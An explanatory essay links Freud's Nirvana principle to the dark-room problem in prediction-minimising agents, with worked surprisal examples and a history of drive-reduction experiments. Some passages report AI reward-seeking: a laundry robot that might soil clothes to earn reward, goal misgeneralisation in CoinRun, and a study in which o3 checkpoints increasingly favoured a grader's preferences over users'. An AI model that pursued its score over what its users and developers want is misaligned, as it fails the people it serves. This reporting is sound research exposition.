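# Freud's Nirvana principle and the dark-room problem in artificial agents

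## What it means for an agent to reduce tension or surprise

Several theories of mind describe an organism as a system that acts to lower some internal quantity. For Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, that quantity was mental tension. For some present-day neuroscientists, it is roughly the error in the brain's predictions of sensory input, and engineers have built artificial agents on similar principles. All of these proposals raise the question of whether a system that acts only to lower an internal quantity ends up seeking a state in which nothing happens.

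Freud (1922) supposed in *Beyond the Pleasure Principle*, first published in German in 1920, that the mind tries to keep its excitation "as low as possible, or at least constant". He called this tendency the Nirvana principle, a term he took from the psychoanalyst Barbara Low. He associated a rise in excitation with unpleasure and a fall with pleasure.

The prediction-error version comes from the free-energy principle, a theory developed chiefly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which holds that organisms survive by keeping their sensory input unsurprising. In *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*, Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) describe the standard objection that such an organism should settle in the nearest dark place where nothing changes, which animals plainly do not do.

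### Agents, models and surprisal

In computer science, an *agent* is a system that repeatedly receives observations and picks actions, which can affect what it observes next. An agent doesn't have to be conscious, so even a thermostat counts as one. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed so far. A *reward* is a number that scores each step, and *reinforcement learning* is the family of methods that adjust a policy so that the agent collects more reward. The reward usually comes from an outside task, such as points in a game, but a designer can also compute it from the agent's own predictions, for instance by subtracting reward for every observation the agent failed to predict.

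To foresee anything, the agent needs a *generative model*, a probabilistic account of how its observations come about. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) builds such a model from a prior and a likelihood. The prior, p(s), is the probability of each hidden state of the world before any evidence. The likelihood, p(o|s), is the probability of an observation o if the world is in state s. Multiplying the two and summing over all hidden states gives p(o), the probability that the model as a whole assigns to the observation.

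The *surprisal* of an observation is the negative logarithm of that probability:

surprisal(o) = −log₂ p(o)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. It is zero for an observation to which the model assigned a probability of 1, and it increases without limit as the probability approaches zero. Buckley and colleagues prefer the word "surprisal" to "surprise" because the quantity measures how atypical an observation is, regardless of how the organism feels about it. A person can be astonished even when surprisal is low. In an example from Friston and colleagues, a person sees a pink elephant in the room and is astonished, although "elephant" may be the interpretation that best explains the sensory data and so keeps surprisal low.

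Suppose a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten. A model with the right odds gives heads a surprisal of −log₂ 0.9, about 0.15 bits, and tails −log₂ 0.1, about 3.32 bits. Its average surprisal over many tosses is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. This is the coin's *entropy*, the average surprisal of a source for a model that predicts it as well as possible. A model that mistakes the coin for a fair one gives each face a probability of one half, so its surprisal is 1 bit on every toss. Learning the true odds would lower its average by 0.53 bits, but no amount of learning could lower it below 0.47 bits, because the tosses themselves are random.

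*Prediction error* is the mismatch between what a model predicts and what the agent observes. It is a close relative of surprisal, and for one common kind of model the relation is exact. Suppose the model's prediction is a bell curve with centre m and variance v. Then, with natural logarithms,

surprisal(o) = (o − m)² / 2v + a term that depends only on v

so that surprisal is the squared error, scaled by how confident the model is, plus a constant. A model that expects a body temperature of 37 °C, give or take half a degree, charges 2 units for a reading of 38 °C. If the model allows two degrees either way, the same reading costs an eighth of a unit.

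Computing p(o) is often impractical because the sum over hidden states can grow exponentially. Under the free-energy principle, the organism therefore lowers a computable substitute, *variational free energy*, which is never smaller than the surprisal. Despite its name, variational free energy is an information-theoretic quantity and shares no units with physical energy or Freud's psychic energy.

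### Low, constant or zero

Saying that a system lowers a quantity doesn't specify where it stops. Freud writes variously of reducing tension, keeping it constant and removing it, which would be three different instructions to an agent.

Here x stands for the agent's tension or surprise, which we assume cannot fall below zero. An agent that aims to make x *as low as possible* takes whichever available action gives the smallest x, however large that value is. An agent that aims to keep x *constant* has a setpoint, the value at which it tries to hold x, and acts to reduce any difference between x and that value. For an agent that aims to make x *exactly zero*, any other value is a failure.

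Suppose all three agents can choose between actions that bring x to 1, 3 or 5, and the setpoint is 5. The minimising agent goes to 1 and stays there. The setpoint agent goes to 5, even if that means raising x. None of these actions satisfies the agent with the zero target, so it has reason to keep looking for a more drastic one. If its own running contributes to x, the only action that works may be to switch itself off. When zero is reachable, the minimising agent and the zero-target agent behave alike, which is probably why people so easily confuse the two.

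A constant target gives much less support to the fear that everything will come to rest. Body temperature is the usual example. Holding it near 37 °C takes eating, shivering, sweating and walking into the shade, and an animal that stopped doing all this would drift to the temperature of its surroundings. Buckley and colleagues treat a desired temperature in just this way, as an expectation in the organism's model which the organism then acts to fulfil. So a variable inside the agent can stand still because the agent does not. (There is a weaker sense of "constant", on which any level will do so long as it never changes. A corpse at room temperature passes that test.)

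It also matters whether a designer rewards an agent for keeping a quantity low or for each reduction in it. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes a laundry robot that earns reward by cleaning dirty clothes, and so might soil clean ones to wash them again. A robot rewarded for having little dirt in the house could wash everything once and stop, but one rewarded for every reduction in dirt needs a steady supply of it. The paper calls any high-reward state in which an agent tries to remain its "dark room", which stretches the term a long way, since a robot that keeps soiling and washing clothes is hardly at rest.

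### Three ways to lower prediction error

Suppose an agent predicts that its room will be at 21 °C, but its thermometer reads 17 °C. It can *change the prediction* to 17 °C. It can *change the world* by turning on the heating. Or it can *change what it senses* by holding the thermometer over a candle, moving to a warmer room, or no longer taking readings. Each of these reduces the error, but only turning on the heating warms the original room.

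Friston and colleagues categorize these changes a little differently. In their scheme, an organism can change its sensory input through action, its predictions through perception, or the model itself, which evolution changes over generations. Their category of action covers both the heating and the candle. It is useful to separate the two for the dark-room problem, because an agent that walks into a dark room has only arranged to receive input that is easy to predict, without repairing or learning anything.

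Which of these ways is open to a system depends on how it is built. A weather-forecasting program can revise its forecasts but cannot change the weather or choose which weather to observe, so it cannot seek out a dark room, however strictly its makers penalise its errors. At the other extreme, an agent may have an expectation that it cannot revise. If it has a fixed expectation of 37 °C and senses 35 °C, it can reduce the error only by acting. Buckley and colleagues make this the core of their account of behaviour, in which an organism must act to change what it senses when perception cannot revise the expectation to match.

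### A world of three rooms

A small invented world with three rooms makes it possible to compare objectives by arithmetic. At each step, the agent receives one signal from the room it is in.

The *dark room* always gives the same signal. The *static room* gives one of eight signals, chosen at random with equal probability at every step, like the snow on an untuned television. Each signal therefore has a surprisal of −log₂ (1/8) = 3 bits, and since past signals don't help predict the next one, there is nothing to learn. The *puzzle room* also has one of eight equally likely signals, but the signal never changes. The agent doesn't know beforehand which signal it will find, so its first observation has a surprisal of 3 bits. After that it knows the signal, and the surprisal is zero.

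| Room | First look | Each later look | Total over ten looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Static | 3 bits | 3 bits | 30 bits |
| Puzzle | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber drew much the same distinctions in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). His theory of curiosity separates what an observer can already predict, what seems likely to stay unpredictable, and what is unpredictable now but will become predictable through learning.

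Suppose an agent in this world aims only to minimise *raw sensory entropy*, meaning the entropy of the whole run of signals it will receive. It knows how each room works, picks one, and stays for n steps. The entropy of the run is 0 bits in the dark room, 3n bits in the static room and 3 bits in the puzzle room, so the agent chooses the dark room for every n. However, the puzzle room's entropy per step is 3/n bits, which approaches zero as the stay gets longer. An agent that minimised only the average entropy per step over an endless stay would therefore be indifferent between the puzzle room and the dark room.

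The result depends on the signals being raw, meaning that the calculation uses only their statistics. The agent in it has no body to feed and no expectation about what sort of place it should be in. Friston and colleagues accept that dark rooms minimise this quantity, which they write H(s), but deny that it is the one organisms minimise. The debate over dark rooms is largely about whether that denial is correct.

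### What training rewards and what the trained system pursues

The three-room calculation assumes that the agent actually pursues the stated objective. For a system that learned its behaviour through training, this is a separate claim that can be false.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if anything. A bottle cap, for example, is designed to keep water in the bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so. Some trained neural networks may likewise be collections of responses that happened to score well, while others may run a search of their own, ranking possible actions by an internal criterion. Hubinger and colleagues call the criterion that the training process applies the *base objective*, and the criterion inside the trained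 network, if there is one, the *mesa-objective*. Training favours networks that score well on the base objective in the training environment, so the mesa-objective can differ from the base objective as long as it gives the same results there.

In a maze where every door is red, a network that has learned to reach doors and a network that has learned to reach red things earn identical rewards. Telling them apart would require a maze with blue doors and some other red objects.

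Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment of this kind with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training. When the researchers then placed it randomly, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the main result and adds that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins everywhere.

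The same lesson applies to the three rooms. Suppose engineers train an agent there with a penalty for surprisal, and the door to the dark room is always on the left. The agent may learn to seek low surprisal or just to turn left, and the engineers could not tell which from its training score. If they then swapped the doors, an agent that had learned to turn left could walk into the static room and stay there, at 3 bits a step, even though the dark room is the optimum under its training objective. A proof that an objective has a dark-room optimum therefore doesn't show that a particular system trained on it seeks dark rooms. Finding that out requires an experiment in which the doors are moved.

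The CoinRun agent learned a stand-in for its reward, but a trained system can also learn to follow the scoring process itself, at the expense of what its designers wanted the score to encourage. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's language model o3 saved at different points of one reinforcement-learning run, which included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and the user or developer prefers the opposite style. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference in behaviour between the two copies showed whose preference the model followed. Later versions favoured the grader more strongly than early ones, while comparisons between other authorities stayed near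 zero. Coding style is far removed from dark rooms, but the dark-room worry requires a system that pursues its score for its own sake, and more training moved the model in that direction in this run.

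## Freud's Nirvana principle and its three possible targets

Between 1892 and 1924 Freud described the regulation of mental tension several times, but he never settled whether its target was zero, the lowest possible level or a constant level. His wording changed with the problem he was trying to explain. In the 1890s he was a neurologist asking how nerve cells deal with stimulation. After the First World War he wanted to explain why people relive experiences that give them no pleasure, and a few years later, why some people seek out pain.

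### Zero and constancy in the 1890s

Freud began with the idea of keeping excitation constant. He was working on hysteria with Josef Breuer, a Viennese physician, and both men explained the illness as excitation that could not find its usual outlets. According to *Principle of Constancy*, an entry in the online psychoanalysis encyclopedia No Subject, Freud sent Breuer a letter and manuscript in 1892 on their shared thesis of "holding constant the amount of excitation". A year later he wrote of a tendency to diminish it.

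Freud's *Project for a Scientific Psychology*, a manuscript he wrote in the autumn of 1895 and sent to his friend Wilhelm Fliess, sets the target level of excitation at zero. Freud wanted psychology to be a natural science that described mental processes as quantities of excitation moving through neurons. By late November he no longer understood the state of mind in which he had "concocted" the manuscript, and he never published it.

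Its first principle, which Freud called neuronic inertia, is that neurons tend to discharge excitation. His model was the reflex, in which a sensory neuron takes in excitation, a motor neuron passes it to a muscle, and the movement uses it up. The most useful movements also end the stimulus, as when a hand jerks away from a flame. Freud thought that such a flight uses up roughly as much excitation as set it off, so an organism that faced only outside stimuli could return to zero excitation every time.

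Hunger, the need to breathe and sexual need upset this arrangement. These stimuli come from inside the body, so the organism can't run away from them, and they stop only when something specific happens in the outside world, such as a meal. Bringing that about takes more excitation than the need itself supplies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hunger supplies one unit of excitation and finding food takes five. A nervous system with nothing in reserve would have only one of the five units it needs, and the hunger would continue.

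Freud concluded that the nervous system has to give up its original trend towards zero and learn to tolerate a store of excitation large enough for action. He called this its *secondary function*; the primary function is discharge. He supposed that neurons can hold this store because resistances at the contacts between them, which physiologists named "synapses" two years later, block the flow. The original trend remains in a weaker form, as a tendency to keep the store as small as possible and prevent any increase.

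Freud equated this weaker tendency with keeping tension constant. The two coincide while the store is at the minimum needed for action. If the store fell below that minimum, a system with a setpoint would rebuild it, but a system that only kept tension down would not need to.

*From the Principle of Inertia to the Death Drive* (Tran The, Ansermet and colleagues, 2020) describes Breuer's view that the nervous system works best at an intermediate level of resting energy and acts to keep that level steady. Breuer therefore assumed something like a setpoint from the beginning, whereas Freud started with a target of zero and adopted something like a setpoint only because the needs of the body made it necessary.

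### From repetition to death

Freud opened *Beyond the Pleasure Principle* with the pleasure principle, the assumption that mental processes start from unpleasant tension and move towards relief. He supported this by quoting Gustav Fechner, a German founder of experimental psychology. Fechner had proposed in 1873 that a conscious process is pleasant as it approaches complete equilibrium beyond one limit, unpleasant as it departs from equilibrium beyond another, and indifferent between the two limits. Freud called the mind's effort to keep excitation low or constant a special case of Fechner's "tendency towards stability".

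Fechner's scale fits Freud's only loosely, because Fechner's measures how settled a process is and Freud's measures how much excitation there is. A strong but perfectly steady excitation would presumably score well on the first and badly on the second. Freud also admitted that he had inferred the constancy principle from the same observations that led him to the pleasure principle, so it gives the pleasure principle no independent support.

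Freud qualified this by saying that pleasure probably depends on how much tension rises or falls in a given time. At the end of the book, he asked whether we feel the level itself as tension and only the change as pleasure or unpleasure. The greatest pleasure he could name, the sexual act, is the sudden release of excitation that has first risen very high. A creature that sought such releases would need tension to release, much as the laundry robot that earns reward for each reduction in dirt needs dirty clothes.

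The pleasure principle can accommodate a good deal of unpleasure. People put off satisfaction when outside circumstances require it, which Freud called the reality principle. Satisfying a repressed wish may also please one part of the mind and distress another. So Freud looked for experiences that people repeat even though the original experience pleased no part of the mind.

Freud's clearest case was the war neuroses, the breakdowns of First World War soldiers, which resembled those of railway collision survivors. These patients kept dreaming that they were back in the disaster and woke in renewed terror, although by day they seemed to prefer not to think about it. Freud had long taught that dreams fulfil wishes, and he now conceded an exception for the first time.

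To explain the dreams, Freud pictured the organism as a small living bubble among energies strong enough to destroy it, with a hardened outer layer that lets through only samples of them. A shock that catches a person unprepared breaks through this layer and floods the mind with excitation. The mind has to "bind" the excess before it can discharge it, which means converting it from a freely moving form into a resting one, a distinction Freud took from Breuer. He suggested that the dreams produce the apprehension that was missing when the shock came, and so help to bring the excitation under control, which has to happen before the pleasure principle can operate.

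Freud held that a system with a high resting charge can bind more incoming excitation, and that a system with a low charge suffers more violent consequences when the barrier breaks. A mind almost free of tension would therefore be the most vulnerable to shock, which counts against zero tension as a state to remain in.

Freud's other well-known example is a game he saw a boy of eighteen months play while they lived in the same house for some weeks. The boy never cried when his mother left him for hours. He would throw a wooden reel on a string over the edge of his curtained cot with a long "o-o-o-oh", which his mother and Freud both took for *fort*, German for "gone". The boy then pulled the reel back and greeted it with a joyful *da*, "there". He played the throwing-away on its own far more often than the whole sequence, so if the game was about his mother, her happy return was probably not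 the point of it.

Freud did not think the game proved much, because the boy might have been turning something that happened to him into something he did, or taking revenge on his mother by sending her away. Freud found a similar pattern in patients who re-enacted childhood rejections with their analyst, and in people whose friendships all ended in the same betrayal. But he considered the shock dreams the least doubtful evidence for a compulsion to repeat that does not depend on pleasure.

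O'Connor (2016), in *Freud on the Death Drive as Existence without Tension*, suggests that even the dreams may not lie beyond the pleasure principle, since mastering the shock would return the dreamer to a state without tension. He also reports an objection from the philosopher Jonathan Lear, who asks why Freud did not simply suppose that the shock had damaged the patient's mind. O'Connor replies that "damage" explains little until someone says what the damage is and why war causes it. Stenner (2025), in *Crisis and Sensemaking*, prefers Freud's own idea of mastery, at least for children's play, and thinks Freud neglected it for a more glamorous explanation. Mastery seems to explain both the game and the dreams without requiring a pull towards death.

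Freud then proposed that a drive is an urge in living matter to restore an earlier state that outside forces made it abandon. (The English translation of 1922 uses "instinct" for the German *Trieb*, which many later writers translate as "drive".) His examples were fish that travel long distances to spawn, which may be seeking the former homes of their kind, and embryos, which pass through the forms of their ancestors before reaching their own. If every drive works to restore an earlier state, then living things evolved only because changes in their surroundings disturbed them, and their drives preserve and repeat the resulting changes.

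The earliest state is the lifeless one. Freud assumed that every living thing dies from internal causes, and concluded that "The goal of all life is death". In his view, even self-preservation serves this goal, because the organism wards off accidents so that it can die in its own way, by the long route it inherited from its ancestors.

Freud hoped that the assumption that living things die from internal causes would "permit of exact refutation", and he turned to biology to test it. The biologist August Weismann held that natural death occurs only in many-celled bodies and that single-celled organisms are potentially immortal. An American named Woodruff had bred one such organism by division for 3,029 generations, moving each to fresh water, and the last was as lively as the first. Other researchers saw their cultures weaken and die, and so did Woodruff when he left the animals in their own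 waste. Freud then saved the theory by giving up the test. He decided that even immortal cells would not refute him, because a drive towards death might be at work in them while life-preserving forces hid its effects.

### The passage that names the principle

Freud first uses the name "Nirvana principle" here, in the sixth of seven chapters. He describes the ruling tendency of mental life as one towards "reduction, keeping at a constant level, or removal of the inner stimulus tension". He counts this tendency among his strongest reasons for believing in death drives.

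The three items on his list support that belief to very different degrees. Removing all tension does suggest death, at least if being alive always involves some tension. Reducing tension leads to death only if nothing stops the reduction, and the *Project* had already named a limit, the store an organism needs in order to act. Keeping tension constant suggests the opposite, because holding a level steady takes continual activity, as with body temperature.

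In the last chapter, Freud again says that the function of the pleasure principle may be to free the mind from excitation altogether, or to keep excitation constant or as low as possible. He cannot yet decide "for either of these conceptions". The word "either" suggests that he still saw two options, as in 1895, with "low or constant" counted as one and zero as the other. Yet in the same sentence he links the function, however one defines it, to a tendency of all living matter to return to "the peace of the inorganic world". Only the zero target clearly supports that link, so he drew the conclusion before deciding whether zero was the target.

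### Life drives as disturbers of the peace

Freud set the life drives, which include sexuality and, by the end of the book, self-preservation, against the death drives. They fit the scheme badly. Researchers had found that some single-celled organisms regain their vigour by joining temporarily and mixing their substance before they separate. Certain chemicals, a rise in temperature or shaking could have the same effect. Freud inferred that joining works by bringing in fresh stimulation. On his account, an organism left to itself evens out its chemical tensions and dies, while joining with a different organism raises those tensions again, and it then has to live them out.

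Freud added, in a single sentence, that there must be one or more best amounts of difference between the partners. This gives the life drives an optimum above zero. None of the three items in the Nirvana formula provides such an optimum, unless "constant" means constant at that level.

Freud also could not say what earlier state the sexual drives restore, since two cells that fuse were not previously one. He turned to a story in Plato's *Symposium*, in which Zeus cuts double-bodied beings in half and the halves long to grow together again. He called it a myth rather than a scientific explanation, but used it because it alone derived the sexual drive from a need to restore an earlier state.

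The book ends by describing the life drives as "disturbers of the peace" that keep bringing tensions whose release we feel as pleasure, while the death drives work unobtrusively. If both groups are equally basic, the tendency to lower tension is only one side of a conflict, and an organism's behaviour depends on the outcome. This is hard to reconcile with Freud's description of the same tendency as the ruling one in mental life.

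Freud was openly unsure of his hypotheses about the drives, writing, "I do not know how far I believe in them". He warned that a theory becomes less trustworthy each time its author combines facts with imagination, as he had done repeatedly, and that biology might one day overthrow his whole theory. He said he was pursuing the idea out of scientific curiosity, or as a devil's advocate. Four years later he was less guarded, and described the two kinds of drive as ones "we believe to be active" in living beings.

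### The revision of 1924

Masochism was the next difficulty, because if the mind's first aim is to avoid unpleasure, nobody should seek pain for its own sake. Freud (1924) took up the problem in "The Economic Problem in Masochism" (*Collected Papers, Volume II*), where "economic" refers to amounts of excitation. He began by correcting his 1920 account, which had treated the Nirvana principle and the pleasure principle as one and so implied that every rise in tension is unpleasant and every fall pleasant.

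Sexual excitement shows that this is wrong, since people enjoy the rise as well as the release. Freud also thought that some falls in tension were unpleasant, but did not give an example. Sugarman (2016), in *Pleasure revised*, suggests boredom. Pleasure must therefore depend partly on some quality of the excitation besides its amount. Freud wrote that this quality might be the rhythm of its rise and fall, but "we do not know".

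Suppose tension stays at 5 for an hour one day and swings evenly between 3 and 7 for an hour the next, so that the average is the same. A mind that felt only the average could not tell the two hours apart, but one that responded to rhythm might find the first tedious and the second delightful. For an agent built to minimise tension, the only thing wrong with the first hour would be that 5 is more than zero.

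Freud now separated the principles and gave each its own source and aim. The Nirvana principle belongs to the death drives, and its aim is to reduce the quantity of excitation. The life drives have modified it into the pleasure principle, whose aim is the unknown quality. The reality principle comes from the influence of the outside world, and its aim is postponement, which means tolerating unpleasant tension for a time. The three usually coexist, though they sometimes conflict.

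Freud also changed his description of the target. In 1924 he wrote that the mind tries to eliminate excitation, or at least to keep it as low as possible. This formula no longer included keeping excitation constant, although he still traced it to Fechner's tendency to stability.

| Text | Zero | As low as possible | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Breuer, 1892 | – | – | yes |
| *Project*, 1895, original trend | yes | – | – |
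| *Project*, 1895, after the secondary function | – | yes | yes |
| *Beyond the Pleasure Principle*, 1920, chapter I | – | yes | yes |
| *Beyond the Pleasure Principle*, 1920, chapter VII | yes | yes | yes |
| Masochism essay, 1924 | yes | yes | – |

The revision weakens the case that Freud had made in 1920. He had then argued that the tendency to lower tension shows itself in the pursuit of pleasure, and that this tendency is evidence for death drives. Once pleasure can accompany rising tension, a person's pursuit of pleasure says little about any tendency towards zero. (Later experiments on drive reduction put a related question to animals, whether only a fall in tension can reward them.)

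The Nirvana principle would also be hard to observe in other ways. Freud supposed that the life drives turn most of the death drive outwards, through the muscles, where it appears as aggression and the will to power. Some of it stays inside, bound to sexual excitement, as the original form of masochism. He wrote that analysts never deal with either kind of drive in a pure state, because the two fuse in varying proportions. By his own account, then, nobody has observed an organism that simply sought to remove all tension.

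### Biology, thermodynamics and the ego

The French psychoanalysts Jean Laplanche and Jean-Bertrand Pontalis raised the most direct objection to the zero target in their dictionary of psychoanalysis (1967). As Tran The and colleagues quote them, such a principle can appear "an aberration from the point of view of the life sciences". A living body maintains differences from its surroundings, such as a higher temperature and reserves of energy, and a principle that abolishes every stable difference of level can't explain how it works. Freud had partly anticipated this objection with the secondary function, but he treated that function as a concession to the needs of life and kept zero as the nervous system's first aim. Laplanche and Pontalis object to starting from zero at all.

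They also point out that Freud used the word "inertia" loosely. In Newton's physics, inertia is the property by which bodies stay at rest or keep moving unless a force acts on them. Freud used the word for an active tendency of a whole system to expel what moves through it. Newtonian inertia would keep a moving excitation in motion and would never bring a disturbed system back to rest.

Tran The and colleagues answer the charge of aberration by placing Freud among physicists. He trained in Vienna in the laboratory of Ernst Brücke, who belonged to a circle around Hermann von Helmholtz that had sworn to explain organisms by physical and chemical forces alone. The *Project*, they argue, follows the plan of Newton's *Principia*, first defining a quantity and then giving the laws of its motion. They connect Breuer's constancy with the first law of thermodynamics, that energy is conserved, and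 Freud's zero with the second, that differences such as those of temperature tend to even out. Rudolf Clausius expressed the second law in 1865 by saying that the entropy of the universe tends to a maximum. (This is entropy in the physical sense, a measure of how far such evening-out has gone, and not the average surprisal of a source.)

On this reading, an organism and its environment together form a closed system that drifts towards equilibrium, which for the organism is death. Freud's 1920 remark about the evening-out of chemical tensions seems to fit this reading. The reading is persuasive as history, though it rests more on Freud's education and on parallels in his writing than on anything he said about Clausius.

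The appeal to the second law is much weaker as a defence of the death drive. The law describes what happens to a closed system as a whole, whatever its parts are doing. A hot stone and a hedgehog both eventually reach the temperature of their surroundings, but this doesn't mean that either has a drive to get there, and the hedgehog eats throughout its life to delay it. Tran The and colleagues acknowledge that matter far from equilibrium can form ordered patterns when energy flows through it. They suggest recasting the death drive in terms of free energy, an idea that other writers have developed.

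They also appeal to Claude Bernard, the French physiologist who argued that life involves the constant destruction of the body's tissues. But in Bernard's account the body constantly repairs this damage, so it supports Breuer more than Freud. Stenner makes the same objection to Freud's choice of model. A system at thermodynamic equilibrium has used up all its possible changes, while a living thing keeps its balance by changing continuously. Stenner compares it to a skier who stays upright on a slope by making small adjustments the whole way down.

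O'Connor avoids the biological objection by reading "death" figuratively. In Freud's later theory, the ego is the part of the mind shaped by outside reality. It postpones satisfactions and tries to live up to an image of what the person should be. O'Connor takes the relevant tension to be the strain of these demands, and reads the Nirvana principle as describing a wish to be rid of the self that makes them. A person can then be without tension either by having their needs comfortably met, which is pleasure, or by ceasing to be someone who has those needs.

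He gives several reasons for this. Freud wrote little about suicide, which would be odd if he had meant the destruction of the body. Schopenhauer, whose views on death Freud had likened to his own, used the word Nirvana for the end of the individual will rather than of the organism. And the death of the body isn't really a return to an earlier state of the person, because the person no longer has states. O'Connor finds the pattern in patients who no longer care what they are supposed to be or achieve, and suggests drug addiction may sometimes take this form.

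The reading gives analysts a principle they can use, but it requires setting aside much of what Freud wrote. Freud spent pages on whether single-celled organisms die, and in 1924 he still wrote that the death drives aim to lead life into "the stability of an inorganic state". The psychoanalyst Hanna Segal, whom O'Connor discusses, asked why the patients in whom the death drive seems strongest suffer so much if the drive aims at not feeling. She answered that the part of the self that wants to live feels the threat and is in pain, and she suspected that the Nirvana principle idealises death. O'Connor replies that her question assumes death is meant literally, as something to dread. He believes that the ego itself is the source of the pain, so losing it would be a relief.

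## Drive reduction after Freud: experiments, setpoints and stopping

Freud's principle was hard to test because no instrument can measure the tension in a mind. Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, turned a similar idea into one that experimenters could test on hungry rats. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), he proposed that a bodily need such as hunger produces a *drive*, an uncomfortable state that makes the animal active. If the drive falls soon after a response, the animal becomes more likely to make that response when the need returns. Hull's theory dominated the psychology of motivation through the 1940s, according to *Competence motivation*, an online teaching text.

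In simplified form, Hull multiplied two quantities:

tendency to respond = habit strength × drive

Habit strength grows as relief repeatedly follows the response. For example, if a rat's habit of pressing a lever has a strength of 5 and its drive is 4, its tendency to press the lever is 5 × 4 = 20 (the numbers are invented). When its drive is zero, the tendency is zero, however strong the habit. Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, compared drive in this sense to an engine without a steering gear.

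Hull's theory had no death drive, and his rats had to eat and drink to reduce their drives. But the theory's target for drive was zero, and an animal that reached it would have no reason to move. James Olds, whose experiments did much to discredit the theory, recalled in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* that it made behaviour "a downhill course toward quiescence", interrupted only by accidents from outside. If so, a well-fed, comfortable animal should be inactive, and only a reduction in drive should reward an animal. Experimenters soon found exceptions to both predictions.

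### Activity without need

Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys learned to take apart a mechanical puzzle even though they got no food or other reward for opening it. The experimenters had left the puzzle, which was made of several fastenings, in the monkeys' cages for twelve days. They credited the monkeys with a "manipulation drive", which kept Hull's vocabulary, although it is hard to say what discomfort a monkey relieves by opening a puzzle.

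Hebb, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, collected other cases that were hard to explain by drive reduction. Rats that could reach food by a short, direct path often took a longer and more variable one. Animals also worked for saccharin, which is sweet but supplies no energy, and for copulation that the experimenter interrupted. Neither reward satisfies the need that supposedly makes it rewarding. Hebb did not think that learned rewards explained these results, though a defender of Hull could argue that sweetness had become attractive through its past association with food.

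The experiment closest to a real dark room took place in Hebb's department. William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott paid male students $20 a day plus room and board to do nothing, and published the study in 1954. Time's *Twilight of the Brain* describes a soft bed in a soundproofed cubicle, goggles that let through only a foggy glow, and cardboard gauntlets over thick gloves. The students could have food whenever they asked and were in no pain, so under Hull's theory they had little reason to want anything else.

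Hebb reported that students were content for perhaps four to eight hours and then became increasingly unhappy. Some asked for a recorded talk on the dangers of alcohol, written for six-year-olds, sometimes 15 to 20 times in thirty hours. Others repeatedly requested an old stock-market report. One student who badly needed money left for a labouring job that paid $7 or $8 a day. Freud had supposed in 1924 that a fall in tension could be unpleasant, and the cubicle seems to be an example.

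Low input also did not quiet the mind. Students told the experimenters that after four or five hours they could no longer follow a train of thought. Some saw patterns of dots, and later whole scenes, including a procession of squirrels carrying sacks across the snow. According to Time, some students lasted six days and others quit after one.

Days of confinement in gloves and goggles could also have made the students miserable, apart from the lack of stimulation. But confinement alone doesn't explain why students asked for the stock-market report, since hearing it did not make them any less confined. Hebb describes typical and striking cases without counting how many students behaved in each way. His account is therefore good evidence that some comfortable people will go to trouble for almost any stimulation, but weaker evidence of how common this is.

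Hebb saw that drive theory could explain the result by adding a drive to seek varied stimulation. But this drive falls when stimulation rises. A student who asks for the alcohol talk then reduces a drive by raising his level of excitation, so the theory no longer implies that drive reduction leads to stillness.

Hebb proposed that each animal has an optimal level of *arousal*, the general activation that sensory input produces through the brain stem. Changes in arousal are rewarding when they bring it closer to this level, which is constant and well above zero. He used this to explain why people enjoy thrillers and hard games of bridge but often freeze or move about aimlessly when their building is on fire. Hebb admitted that the proposal was incomplete, since not every mild threat or puzzle is attractive and he couldn't yet say which ones are.

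### Rats that stimulated their own brains

Olds began with a rat that had an electrode in or near its hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. He gave it a half-second pulse of current each time it entered one corner of its enclosure. After the first pulse, the rat wandered off and came back. It came back sooner after the second, and after the third it stayed. Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* that brain stimulation could act as a reward.

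They next let rats deliver the current themselves by stepping on a pedal. Olds (1958) reports in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* that a rat receiving no current pressed about 25 times in its first hour, mostly because the pedal lay under the only opening in the box, and five times an hour or less after that. Rats with a rewarding electrode pressed 200 or more times an hour, and up to 7,000 at the best sites. In one early experiment, Olds spread 76 electrodes across the middle and front of the brain. The rats sought the current at 36 points and avoided it at 11, while stimulation at the rest had no effect on motivation.

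Hull's defenders could reasonably reply that each pulse might have created something like an itch, which the next pulse relieved. Olds answered this with a maze in which the only reward was current at the far end. Any itch should have gone by the first run of each day, 24 hours after the last pulse. Yet the rats still headed for the current, and their average time for that run fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to about 50, 30 and 12 on the next three.

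The reward was also strong enough to compete with real needs. Rats crossed an electrified floor to reach the pedal, and put up with more pain than hungry rats did for food. In another experiment, rats had 45 minutes a day to eat, which was just enough to keep them healthy. When the experimenters offered brain stimulation in the same period, the rats almost stopped eating and would have starved if the experimenters had not intervened.

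Olds concluded that the brain can't be acting mainly to decrease its own excitation, because so much of the brain produces behaviour that increases it. That reason is less certain than his experimental results, since current at one spot excites nearby cells, but those cells may quiet others, and he didn't measure total excitation. His results are much stronger evidence against the claim that only relief can be a reward.

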